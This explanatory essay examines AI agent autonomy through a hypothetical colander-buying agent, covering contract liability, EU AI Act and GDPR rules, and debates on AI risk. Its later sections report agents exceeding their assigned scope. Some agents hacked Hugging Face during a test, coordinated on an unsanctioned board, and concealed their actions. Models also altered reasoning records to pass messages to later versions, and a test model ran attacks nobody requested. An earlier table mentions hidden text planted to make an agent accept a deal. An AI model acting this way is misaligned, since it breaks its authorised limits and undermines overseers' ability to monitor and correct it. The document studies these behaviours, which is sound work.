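The statute may not apply to the $4.60 deal, because a factory demanding payment isn't obviously claiming that an AI caused harm. That hardly matters, since the firm already has little defense under contract law.

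### Who pays for the colanders

Whether the $4.60 acceptance binds the firm depends mostly on what the sales manager knew and what the parties had agreed beforehand. The likely answers below assume ordinary contract principles and a rule like UNCITRAL's optional article, and they could differ between countries.

| Situation | Is the firm bound? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The manager knew nothing of the limit | Probably | The firm used the system to negotiate, and its acceptance looked genuine |
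| The AI had said earlier that it could pay at most $4.00 | Uncertain | Buyers often bluff about limits, so she may have thought the firm had raised its offer |
| The owner had warned her that any acceptance above $4.00 would be an error | Probably not | She knew that the firm did not expect to pay more |
| Both sides had agreed that only a signed order counts | No | An email is not the agreed way to accept |
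| The manager had hidden text in her message telling the AI to accept | Probably not | She knew that she had caused an acceptance the firm did not intend |

The first situation is the most likely. The manager can't tell from the price that anything is wrong, because $4.60 is only 15% above the limit and other factories had quoted $6. In *Quoine*, the price was 250 times the market rate and the trades still stood. The owner's belief that the system would never exceed $4.00 also resembles the buyers' belief that the exchange wouldn't fail, because both are mistakes about how software would behave, not about the price in the contract.

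Refusing to pay could lose the firm more money. If it takes the colanders, it loses $2,000, the difference between their price and what they are worth to it. If it breaks the contract, a court would normally aim to put the factory in the position it would have been in had the firm kept the contract. The factory would have accepted $3.50 a colander, so the deal is worth up to $1.10 a colander to it, or $5,500 in all. The owner would do better to call the factory at once and ask to cancel, before the manager books machine time.

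The firm might then try to recover its loss from the programmer, whose check covered purchase orders but not emails. Whether it succeeds depends on their contract, which may limit or exclude such claims. If the owner programmed the check, or never asked for one that covered emails, the firm bears the loss.

### "Only a tool" and "acted by itself"

It makes almost no difference to the factory whether the owner calls the system a tool or says it acted by itself, because the firm faces a bill for $23,000 either way. If the system was only a tool, the firm used it to accept the offer. If it acted by itself, the firm had still assigned it to negotiate, and American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without review.

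How the software works can still affect the result when a rule depends on what people knew or could have foreseen. A court can ask Boonen why he chose a price of 10 bitcoin, but it can't ask anyone why the colander agent chose $4.60. That can matter in disputes about mistake, negligence or unexpected actions, where the legal question is how predictable the software was to the people involved, and a system can be unpredictable without having a will of its own.

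UNCITRAL's guide says that AI systems can pursue objectives people have set instead of only performing actions people have specified, which describes the colander agent fairly well. The guide also calls automated systems tools with no independent will, and its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would infer such a will. A defender of the "no autonomy" claim might cite this language, but it establishes who must pay the factory and is consistent with the AI having chosen the price.

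## How AI regulation treats autonomy

Contract law deals with the colander system after it has agreed to a bad price, but regulators have to decide in advance which software needs rules. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, uses the word "autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. A system needs very little autonomy to meet that definition, and the duties that follow depend mostly on the system's purpose. From here on, we assume that the colander firm and the factory are both in the EU.

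### A low bar for autonomy

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the system need not have chosen them.

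Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains the phrase about autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", along with some capability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only systems whose every function a person operates by hand fail this autonomy test. A system still has some independence when a person supplies all the input, provided it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.

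By that standard, a chatbot has some autonomy when the owner asks it for ten kitchen products and picks one, because the owner didn't specify the ten. The colander workflow also has some autonomy, even though the owner corrects the specification and sends every offer. The owner approves the system's output only after the system has produced it, so the approval doesn't change how independently the system produced it.

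To count as an AI system, software must infer as well as have some autonomy. A thermostat does not infer, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote, and recital 12 excludes software of that kind. The European Commission also excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and judges positions by built-in rules of thumb. In the supplier search, a spreadsheet that sorts 400 factories by price is ordinary data processing, while a language model used to pick the best three is an AI system.

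The definition counts against the claim that the product chain involves no autonomy, but it doesn't establish whether the chain involves a lot. The Commission's own examples of AI include an email spam filter, and few people would say that their spam filter acts independently in any interesting sense. A defender of the "no autonomy" claim can therefore fairly object that meeting the definition doesn't prove much.

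The Commission distinguishes between recommendations and decisions. A recommendation is a suggestion that a person will evaluate, such as a candidate to hire, and it becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The agent's choice of a folding colander as a product is a recommendation if the owner must approve it before the design work starts, and a decision if the agent goes straight on to the drawings.

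By the Commission's distinction, a shortlist is both a recommendation and a decision. The workflow recommends the three factories it shows the owner, but the software has decided against the other 397, because it rejects them automatically and nobody evaluates the rejection.

### The OECD's definition

The EU took much of the wording of its AI definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that had already agreed on one. The OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that varies from one AI system to another, while the European Commission treats some autonomy as necessary for a system to count as an AI system.

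In an explanatory memorandum, the OECD defines an AI system's autonomy as the degree to which it can learn or act without human involvement, after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. Under this definition, a system gets its autonomy through delegation, so the owner's handing over the job can't show that the system lacks autonomy.

According to the OECD memorandum, an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a person who began its development, even when nobody stated them. Some systems nonetheless develop implicit sub-objectives, and some set objectives for other systems. The colander agent develops a sub-objective when it starts looking for a factory that moulds silicone, and it would set an objective for another system if it told another agent to find a cheaper courier. A defender who reserves "autonomy" for systems that choose their own ultimate goals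 would have to say that the OECD uses the word wrongly, because on the OECD's account no AI system has ever chosen its own ultimate goals.

### Duties that depend on use

Most systems that meet the EU's definition face few duties or none. The Act prohibits a small number of practices, regulates "high-risk" systems heavily and imposes transparency duties on some others. The European Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems won't be subject to any requirements under the Act, which is a slight overstatement because firms that provide or use AI must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. A recent law amending the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), weakened this duty but kept it.

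A system can be high-risk in two ways. One applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples of such products. The colander contains no AI, and software that designs a colander isn't a component of it, so this route doesn't apply even if a thin wall makes the colander dangerous. Other product safety laws would cover that danger.

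The other way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, and they don't include market research, product design, choosing a manufacturer or negotiating a purchase.

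The product chain could still include a use on the EU's high-risk list. For example, the colander system might score market traders' personal finances before letting them pay after 30 days. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is on the list, though assessing only companies' credit is not. Hiring is also listed, so the café agent in Stockholm was doing work of a kind the EU treats as high-risk when it recruited staff, but not when it ordered eggs.

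So a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to consider can be classified as high-risk, even though an agent that spends $20,000 on colanders without asking anyone can fall outside that category. This makes sense if the law's purpose is to protect people's safety and rights, but it would make little sense as a ranking by autonomy.

A developer can't take a system off the Annex III list by involving a person, for example by requiring someone to approve the results. In its draft, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Once a system is high-risk, human oversight is one of the Act's requirements.

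The developer's description of the system's purpose can matter more than what the colander firm does with it. Suppose the firm buys a general business agent whose maker advertises it for every company task, including recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft, broad marketing can bring high-risk uses within the agent's intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements promote them. If the maker sells the agent only for purchasing and the firm's owner repurposes it for recruitment, the owner may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed under their own name.

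These guidelines are a draft and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### The legal counterpart of an assisted task

The argument for no autonomy begins with the premise that every step of the chain is an assisted task. Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains the nearest thing to a legal definition of one. It lets a provider exempt a system that has an Annex III use if the system doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system qualifies if its intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

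1. It is a narrow procedural task, such as converting text into structured data or detecting duplicates.
2. It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

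The colander business doesn't need the exemption because its uses of AI aren't listed in Annex III. If the EU added "choosing a supplier" to that list, the business could need the exemption, and the draft guidelines explain the four conditions in enough detail to judge each of the firm's tasks separately.

| Task | Closest condition | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling factories' emails as quotes or questions | Narrow procedural task | Probably |
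| Copying prices from forty emails into one table | Narrow procedural task | Probably |
| Scoring the factories and hiding the weakest | Narrow procedural task | No, because scoring is a judgement of value |
| Making the owner's finished offer clearer | Improving completed human work | Probably |
| Raising the price in the owner's finished offer | Improving completed human work | No, because it changes the result |
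| Flagging that the owner's choice of factory breaks with past choices | Detecting patterns | Probably, if the owner then reviews the choice properly |
| Finding the safety rules for silicone kitchenware | Preparatory task | Probably |
| Recommending one factory | Preparatory task | No, because it evaluates the case |
| Bargaining over the price | None | No |

In ordinary speech, all but the last of these might count as assistance. The exemption is narrower because the European Commission asks whether the software affects the substance of the decision. A system that lists the applicable safety rules supplies general information, but one that recommends the factory in Porto has assessed particular factories. That assessment is more than preparation, even if the owner signs off on it.

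On this reading, the first premise therefore fails at the shortlist, well before the negotiation. It does hold for much of the work between those stages, and a firm that used AI only to label emails and tabulate prices could accurately call it an assistant.

The draft also addresses the second premise, that a chain of assisted tasks is itself assisted. The European Commission would assess several AI systems as a single system if they form a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when it is part of such a system. The Commission extends this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A function can keep the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't shape what goes into the decision.

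A recruitment system might consist of three programs. The first extracts qualifications from CVs, the second removes applicants who lack a particular qualification, and the third sorts the rest by years of experience. Each program might look clerical to its programmer, but together they determine which applicants the employer sees. The colander firm's supplier search works the same way, with factories in place of applicants.

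The Commission's stated reason is that developers could otherwise avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. A policy against evasion doesn't by itself prove anything about autonomy. But developers could evade the rules this way only because small tasks can combine into an influential whole. If the second premise were true, a developer who split up a system would gain nothing that the Commission needed to prevent.

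The exemption also never applies if a system with an Annex III use profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, work or economic situation. An AI that negotiates with factories might be profiling if it rates their sales managers by how easily each gives in, but not if it only compares the factories' prices.

### What applies in October 2026

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable this summer, a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the change to delayed technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives the dates that now apply.

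| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Most duties to tell people about AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus left the four conditions in Article 6(3) unchanged but narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the new text, AI that serves only for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rule treats automation the same way as assistance, so even a fully automatic system can be excluded if its failure would not create such a danger.

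### A credit score that counted as a decision

An older EU rule covers decisions made without human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented.

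In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" as a way out by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes. The case (C-634/21) concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. It explained its method only in general terms and pointed out that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

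On that view, the score only helped prepare the decision, which the bank made. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

One of the Court's reasons was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. The agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank could say its decision wasn't solely automated. The applicant would have trouble getting an explanation from either, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

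This rule protects human beings, so a company that owns a factory can't use it to challenge being left off the colander system's shortlist. A self-employed toolmaker might have an argument if the system used his personal data and losing the work affected him seriously enough. The Court was also interpreting the word "decision" in a privacy law and didn't address autonomy in general.

Its reasoning still works as an analogy. Suppose the colander system scores every factory out of 100 and the owner signs with the highest-scoring one. The owner is free to choose another, as the bank was free to lend to someone with a low score. If the owner follows the score nearly every time, the system has in effect chosen the factory when it calculates the scores. If the owner often calls the second- and third-ranked factories and sometimes picks one of them, the score is closer to advice.

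The reasoning in *SCHUFA* makes the owner's habits part of the test, unlike the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. That exemption depends on the task the provider intended the system to perform, so two firms with the same software would get the same classification even if one owner read every quote and the other read none. Under *SCHUFA*, the first owner could count as having made the decision, while the second might not. The *SCHUFA* test is probably the better guide to who decided, because people in experiments often approved requests they should have refused. But it is harder for a regulator to apply, because it requires evidence about how each firm behaves.

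In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a rewording of Article 22, in the same package as the AI changes. White & Case reported after the AI changes took effect that Parliament and the EU's governments were still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

### Rules written with agents in mind

The AI Act doesn't contain the word "agent". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding agents to the Act through the Omnibus and decided against it. The Commission has instead dealt with agents in guidance on Article 50, the part of the Act most likely to affect the colander firm today.

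Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. A firm that commissions a system and uses it under its own name counts as a provider. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's examples of interactive systems include AI agents, chatbots and voice assistants. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also names agents in its explanation of the rule.

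An agent often can't tell who will read its messages. The colander agent may email a factory's general address without knowing whether a sales manager or another AI will answer. Under a draft of the Commission's guidance, as Conventus Law describes it, if the provider can't reliably determine whether an agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The colander agent should therefore say that it is an AI in its first email to every factory.

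The disclosure duty covers direct interaction between the system and a person, so the owner's involvement can change whether it applies. If the AI only drafts offers that the owner reads and sends, the sales manager is corresponding with the owner, and the rule probably doesn't apply to those messages. But if the AI does the bargaining and the owner only signs the final contract, the manager has been dealing with software and has a right to know it.

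Singapore has gone further by issuing guidance specifically for agents, a voluntary governance framework that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to set limits in advance on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data, and to define significant checkpoints at which a person must give approval. Like Feng and colleagues, the framework therefore treats autonomy as something an organisation can set separately from that access. The checkpoints help manage an agent that already has some autonomy, and it remains an agent once they are in place.

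In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on security. In a request for information issued the same month, it described AI agents as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. This description emphasizes what an agent can do outside the software, which suits a request about security because an attacker who takes over an agent can use its powers. A hidden instruction in a factory's email can do more damage if the agent can pay a deposit than if it can only write a summary, whoever set the agent's goal.

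### The tests applied to the colander agent

None of these tests depends on whether a system sets its own ultimate goals. Someone who uses "autonomy" in that sense may be right that the colander agent lacks it, but that doesn't remove any of the duties. The table assumes the agent version of the system, with an owner who approves the product, the contract and the deposit. It includes the United Nations' model contract law for comparison.

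| Legal test | What it depends on | Verdict on the colander agent | Does the owner's approval matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, EU AI Act | Some independence from people, and inference | It is an AI system | No |
| Autonomy, OECD | How far the system can learn or act without people after they delegate to it | Considerable | It lowers the degree |
| High-risk use, Annex III | The intended purpose | Not high-risk, unless it also hires people or scores their credit | No |
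| High-risk product, Article 6(1) | Whether the AI is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product | Not high-risk | No |
| Exempt task, Article 6(3), if choosing suppliers were a listed use | Whether the system materially influences the decision | Not exempt, although some of its tasks would be if they stood alone | Adding an approval isn't enough |
| Duty to disclose, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with a person | It must tell sales managers and customers that it is AI | Only if the owner reads and sends each message |
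| Automated decision, GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA*, by analogy | How strongly a person relies on the output | The system chose the factory if the owner nearly always follows its advice | Yes, if the owner seriously considers the alternatives |
| Automated system, UN model contract law | Whether it can act without necessary human review | It is an automated system, and the firm answers for its deals | No |

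## Whether autonomy marks the start of the danger

A court can decide who owes $23,000 for colanders without deciding whether the software sets its own goals. That question matters more to people who fear an AI catastrophe, because many of them expect the worst danger to come from systems that act without people. If they are right, an AI that runs a business but lacks that kind of autonomy should be fairly safe.

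### Misuse and danger in the model itself

In the 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Suleyman what else a model that can run a business would need to be dangerous. Suleyman distinguished two kinds of danger. People with bad intentions might misuse AI to do serious harm on a large scale, or the model itself might cause mass harm without anyone directing it to.

He thought misuse was the more immediate problem. He saw no evidence that models were heading for the second kind of danger soon, and stood by "a decade timeframe", by which he meant the medium term, not exactly ten years. He still gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that decade.

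He thought two capabilities could bring the danger closer. The first was autonomy, which he described as engineering models to design their own goals, learn to use any tool and make decisions without any human oversight. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which a model changes its own code and retrains itself, so that each version can build the next.

Suleyman didn't set out a full argument about business, but his answers suggest this one:

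1. A model is not dangerous in itself unless it has autonomy or can improve itself recursively.
2. An AI that runs a business for a person, with minor human oversight, has neither.
3. So such an AI is not yet dangerous in itself, though people could misuse it.

The first premise is stronger than anything he said. He called the two capabilities the beginning of a trajectory towards a greater threat, which allows for other routes to danger. Whether the second premise is true depends on how much of his description a system has to meet. The colander agent doesn't retrain itself, its owner sets its goal, and its programmer chose its tools. But it decides what to do next for days at a time without asking anyone.

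Even if the argument works, its conclusion is only moderately reassuring. In the same interview, Suleyman connected his modern Turing test with misuse, saying that if everyone had AIs that could persuade people and get other AIs to do things, individuals would start to have the power of organisations or even states. He was talking about models far larger than those of 2023, but the idea also applies on a small scale. A fraudster running a fake online shop needs people to write the advertisements, answer the victims and move the money. A system that can run a real shop with little supervision could do most of this, so the fraudster would need fewer accomplices.

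So autonomy, in the plain sense of working without people, can make misuse worse even when a person sets every goal. Dividing the dangers into misuse and loss of control also leaves out accidents. When the colander agent advertised its thinned colander as dishwasher-safe, nobody had misused the agent, and it hadn't escaped anyone's control.

### Suleyman's position since 2023

Suleyman now argues for limits on autonomy as company policy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that far exceeds human ability but always serves people. It would have "real restrictions on autonomy" and tend to specialise in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis. Microsoft had just formed a team to build it, and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

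The essay distinguishes alignment, which means making a system care enough about people not to harm them, from containment, which means securing and controlling it. Suleyman thinks a system that keeps improving itself would need both, constantly and for ever. He wrote that nobody he had met, including AI developers and safety researchers, had a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee this.

An AI that passed his 2023 test would not fit his 2025 description well. Designing a colander, negotiating by email and buying advertisements are different kinds of work, so a system that does all three is hardly specialised. But he presents specialisation as a tendency rather than a strict rule, so the AI might still qualify if its owner kept it within firm limits.

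According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft AI's September 2026 draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require future Microsoft models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It would also bar them from creating goals independently or expanding a task beyond what people had authorised. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* adds that a model should fail a task if it can't complete it within the rules.

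Suppose every factory quotes $6 and the colander agent can't find a cheaper design. Under such a code, it should report that it has failed rather than borrow money in the firm's name to pay the higher price. The ban on creating goals is harder to apply, because an agent can't do much without subgoals. If "find a factory in another country" counts as a new goal, the agent has to ask the owner constantly; otherwise, someone has to decide which subgoals an assignment covers.

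Microsoft doesn't claim to have solved this. NDTV Profit reports that the company has not yet used the code in training and planned to revise it after a six-week consultation, and that it calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how models behave.

Suleyman also opposes giving AI a legal status that would let it own assets and trade. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'* quotes his warning to CNBC against a "silicon species" that competes with people for resources and can "set its own goals". The colander agent also trades, but the firm owns the colanders and keeps the profit. An AI that earned money for itself could spend it on things no owner wanted, such as computers to run more copies of itself.

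Suleyman's urgency has changed more than his account of the danger. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* summarises, in Italian, an interview in which he said that alignment was not enough and that developers also had to reduce systems' autonomy and decide which tools they could use. He was open to slowing development of the most advanced models when safety measures fell behind. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 he was telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it".

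### Tools that advise and agents that act

The idea of keeping AI safe by not letting it act is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both can make the same calculation, and they differ in what happens next:

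```
tool:   find the action that scores best
        show it to a person, with its likely results and the alternatives

agent:  find the action that scores best
        carry it out
```

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It finds routes better than most people can, but the driver decides whether to follow them. As a tool, the colander system might recommend offering a factory $3.70 and show what would probably happen at $3.60 or $3.80. The owner would then decide whether to write to the factory. This arrangement best justifies calling the product chain "assisted".

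The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents. One reason is that people are slow, so a business that waits for them will lose to one that doesn't. If a negotiation takes 30 messages from the firm, an owner who checks the system's suggestions twice a day would need 15 days to send them. An agent could send them all in an afternoon if the factory answered quickly.

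Gwern's other reason is that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. The colander agent could order a sample and ask someone to put it through a dishwasher, while a tool would have to rely on whatever information the owner gave it. If Gwern is right, a developer who gives up agency for safety will end up with a less intelligent system.

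The evidence so far only partly supports the economic argument. Developers do build agents, and experienced users of programming agents tend to approve fewer individual actions. But Pan and colleagues found developers who deliberately gave up capability to keep control, and Alibaba's sourcing agent still stops before placing an order. The pressure to remove people also varies between buyers. A firm that orders colanders once a year can wait two weeks, but a retailer that bargains with thousands of small suppliers gains much more from automating the process.

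In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the choice between a passive tool and one powerful agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, these services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents with broad, long-term goals, but he argued that they wouldn't need such agents to get most of the benefits.

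In Drexler's model, the colander firm could buy market research from one service, a design from another and a negotiated quote from a third. No single system would have the goal of making the firm rich. But something has to connect the services, and if an agent does, it may end up with most of the freedom that Drexler's approach was meant to limit. Drexler could answer that this task can be limited too. An agent that has to sell 5,000 colanders by March and then stop is safer than one that has to maximise the firm's profit indefinitely.

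Technology has also developed a little differently than he pictured. He emphasised many specialised systems, but one general model can now research, design and bargain. A developer can still give each copy of the model one narrow job, but its instructions and tools then set the limits, because the model could do the other jobs too.

### An AI that only explains

In a more recent proposal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to remove agency from the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system would not answer confidently when several theories fitted the evidence.

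Such a system could estimate the chance that a factory would accept $3.70, or that a thin colander would warp in the dishwasher. It wouldn't write to the factory or have any stake in whether the deal went through. Bengio and colleagues argue that language-model chatbots are different because training them to imitate and please people may give them goals that nobody intended.

Gwern's objection applies here too, since a firm that wants colanders will also want a system that can order them. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

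The right threshold depends on how many actions the agent takes. Suppose the guardrail lets through any action with up to a 0.1% chance of serious harm. If an agent takes 300 actions, each at that limit and independent of the others, the chance of at least one serious harm is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% for the whole chain, the guardrail would need a limit of about 1 in 30,000 for each action. It would be difficult to estimate the risk of such a rare event that precisely. The Scientist AI is also still a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the most capable agents.

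Mitchell and colleagues oppose only fully autonomous agents, the top level of their scale. They examined how values including accuracy, privacy, security and safety were affected as users gave up more control. Some effects were mixed. For example, more autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient. But they found that the risks to privacy, security and safety grew at every step, and they found no clear benefit that only full autonomy could provide.

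One of the paper's examples is close to the colander business. An agent given access to a bank account to make buying easier could also drain the account. Another example comes from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false.

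Mitchell and colleagues survey possible harms through reasoning and don't measure how often they happen. Their explanation of the security risk is persuasive, though. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting strangers. An agent that can write and run any code may get round such a block in a way its developers didn't foresee.

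### Agents that broke limits while doing their jobs

In Suleyman's argument, an assigned goal is a reason to think a system is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity abilities. People had given the agents their task, and the agents did not start out with the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. Tom's Guide reported that some of the agents also tried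 to conceal what they had done.

Suleyman called the incident a "warning shot". The incident is also a problem for his 2023 account of autonomy, because it isn't clear that the agents designed their own goals. They had an assigned task, and finding out how the scoring worked was a subgoal that would help them complete it.

A defender of the account has two options. The defender can say that this subgoal counts as a new goal because nobody had authorised it. But then the colander agent also creates new goals, which makes the second premise of the argument about business doubtful. Alternatively, the defender can say that only ultimate goals count, so the agents lacked autonomy in the relevant sense. But then systems without autonomy have already broken into another company, and the first premise looks weak. Either way, having an assigned goal did not keep the agents within their limits.

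Suleyman's ten-year estimate was about mass harm, and the defender could fairly say that this incident was nowhere near a catastrophe. But the argument also used goals to explain what would make a model dangerous, and that explanation doesn't fit the incident he now uses as a warning.

Other results support the same conclusion. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra wasn't necessarily more willing to break the rules, since completing an attack also requires skill, and Sol may have tried more often than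 it succeeded.

OpenAI then shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This failure to keep to an assignment would worry an owner whose only protection is a mandate written into the agent's instructions.

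Some reports also raise doubts about how people would notice a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had communicated through unsanctioned message boards and uploaded files to the internet, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. Suleyman told CNBC that OpenAI had also found models altering the record of their own reasoning to leave messages for a later version of themselves, and that nobody knew why. If a model can edit the notes its owner relies on, reading those notes is a poor check. The colander agent is safer in one respect, because its program, not the model, records each action and its result.

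### From security tests to selling colanders

Researchers chose the tasks behind AISI's 29.2% figure because they involve breaking into computers, so an agent that goes too far is likely to do so by breaking into the wrong one. They also switched off protections that ordinary customers can't remove. An agent asked to compare colander factories has less reason to consider attacking anyone and might not have the tools to do it, so the figure doesn't predict how often AI purchasing agents will attack their suppliers.

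The July incident also depended on scale. Its 1,200 agents could divide the work and share what they found, while a small firm might run one agent, or ten. In a security test, even people can find it hard to tell allowed targets from forbidden ones, which may have made some violations easier.

The reason for the violations does carry over to commerce. In these tests, going beyond the assignment helped, or seemed to help, with completing it. The colander agent would get a better price if it knew the factory's reservation price, and it might find that number in a document the factory had put online by accident. It could also agree to terms from an email address that the owner never meant it to use. The shopkeeping models that invented rival quotes had already shown, without any hacking, that an AI pursuing profit can use methods its owner did not ask for.

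The security tests are therefore useful evidence that instructions alone don't reliably keep a capable model within its scope, but we can learn little from them about how often it would leave that scope while buying kitchenware. Estimating that rate would require tests with realistic tools and ordinary safeguards, in which an agent could profit by reading a factory's private files or exceeding its authority. The shop simulations come closest, but their suppliers have no private files to read.

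### Autonomy in companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks defining which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The earliest versions treated autonomy, including the ability to make money, as a danger in itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 gave its highest autonomy risk rating to a model that could, for example, survive and copy itself at a profit with minimal human direction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

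Later versions of the companies' safety frameworks moved the emphasis to AI's ability to do AI research. In April 2025, OpenAI set thresholds for AI self-improvement and put long-range autonomy and self-replication among the subjects it studies without formal thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already made the ability to do AI research the main test.

| Framework | What crosses the threshold | Would running the colander business cross it? |
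|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Surviving and copying itself at a profit with minimal direction, among other possibilities | No, though a profit would be evidence of part of the ability |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Acquiring resources and using them to run more copies of itself | No, because the money goes to the firm and buys colanders |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher at the company | No |
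| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fully automating the work of a team improving AI, at a similar cost | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Giving every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer (the lower of two levels) | No |

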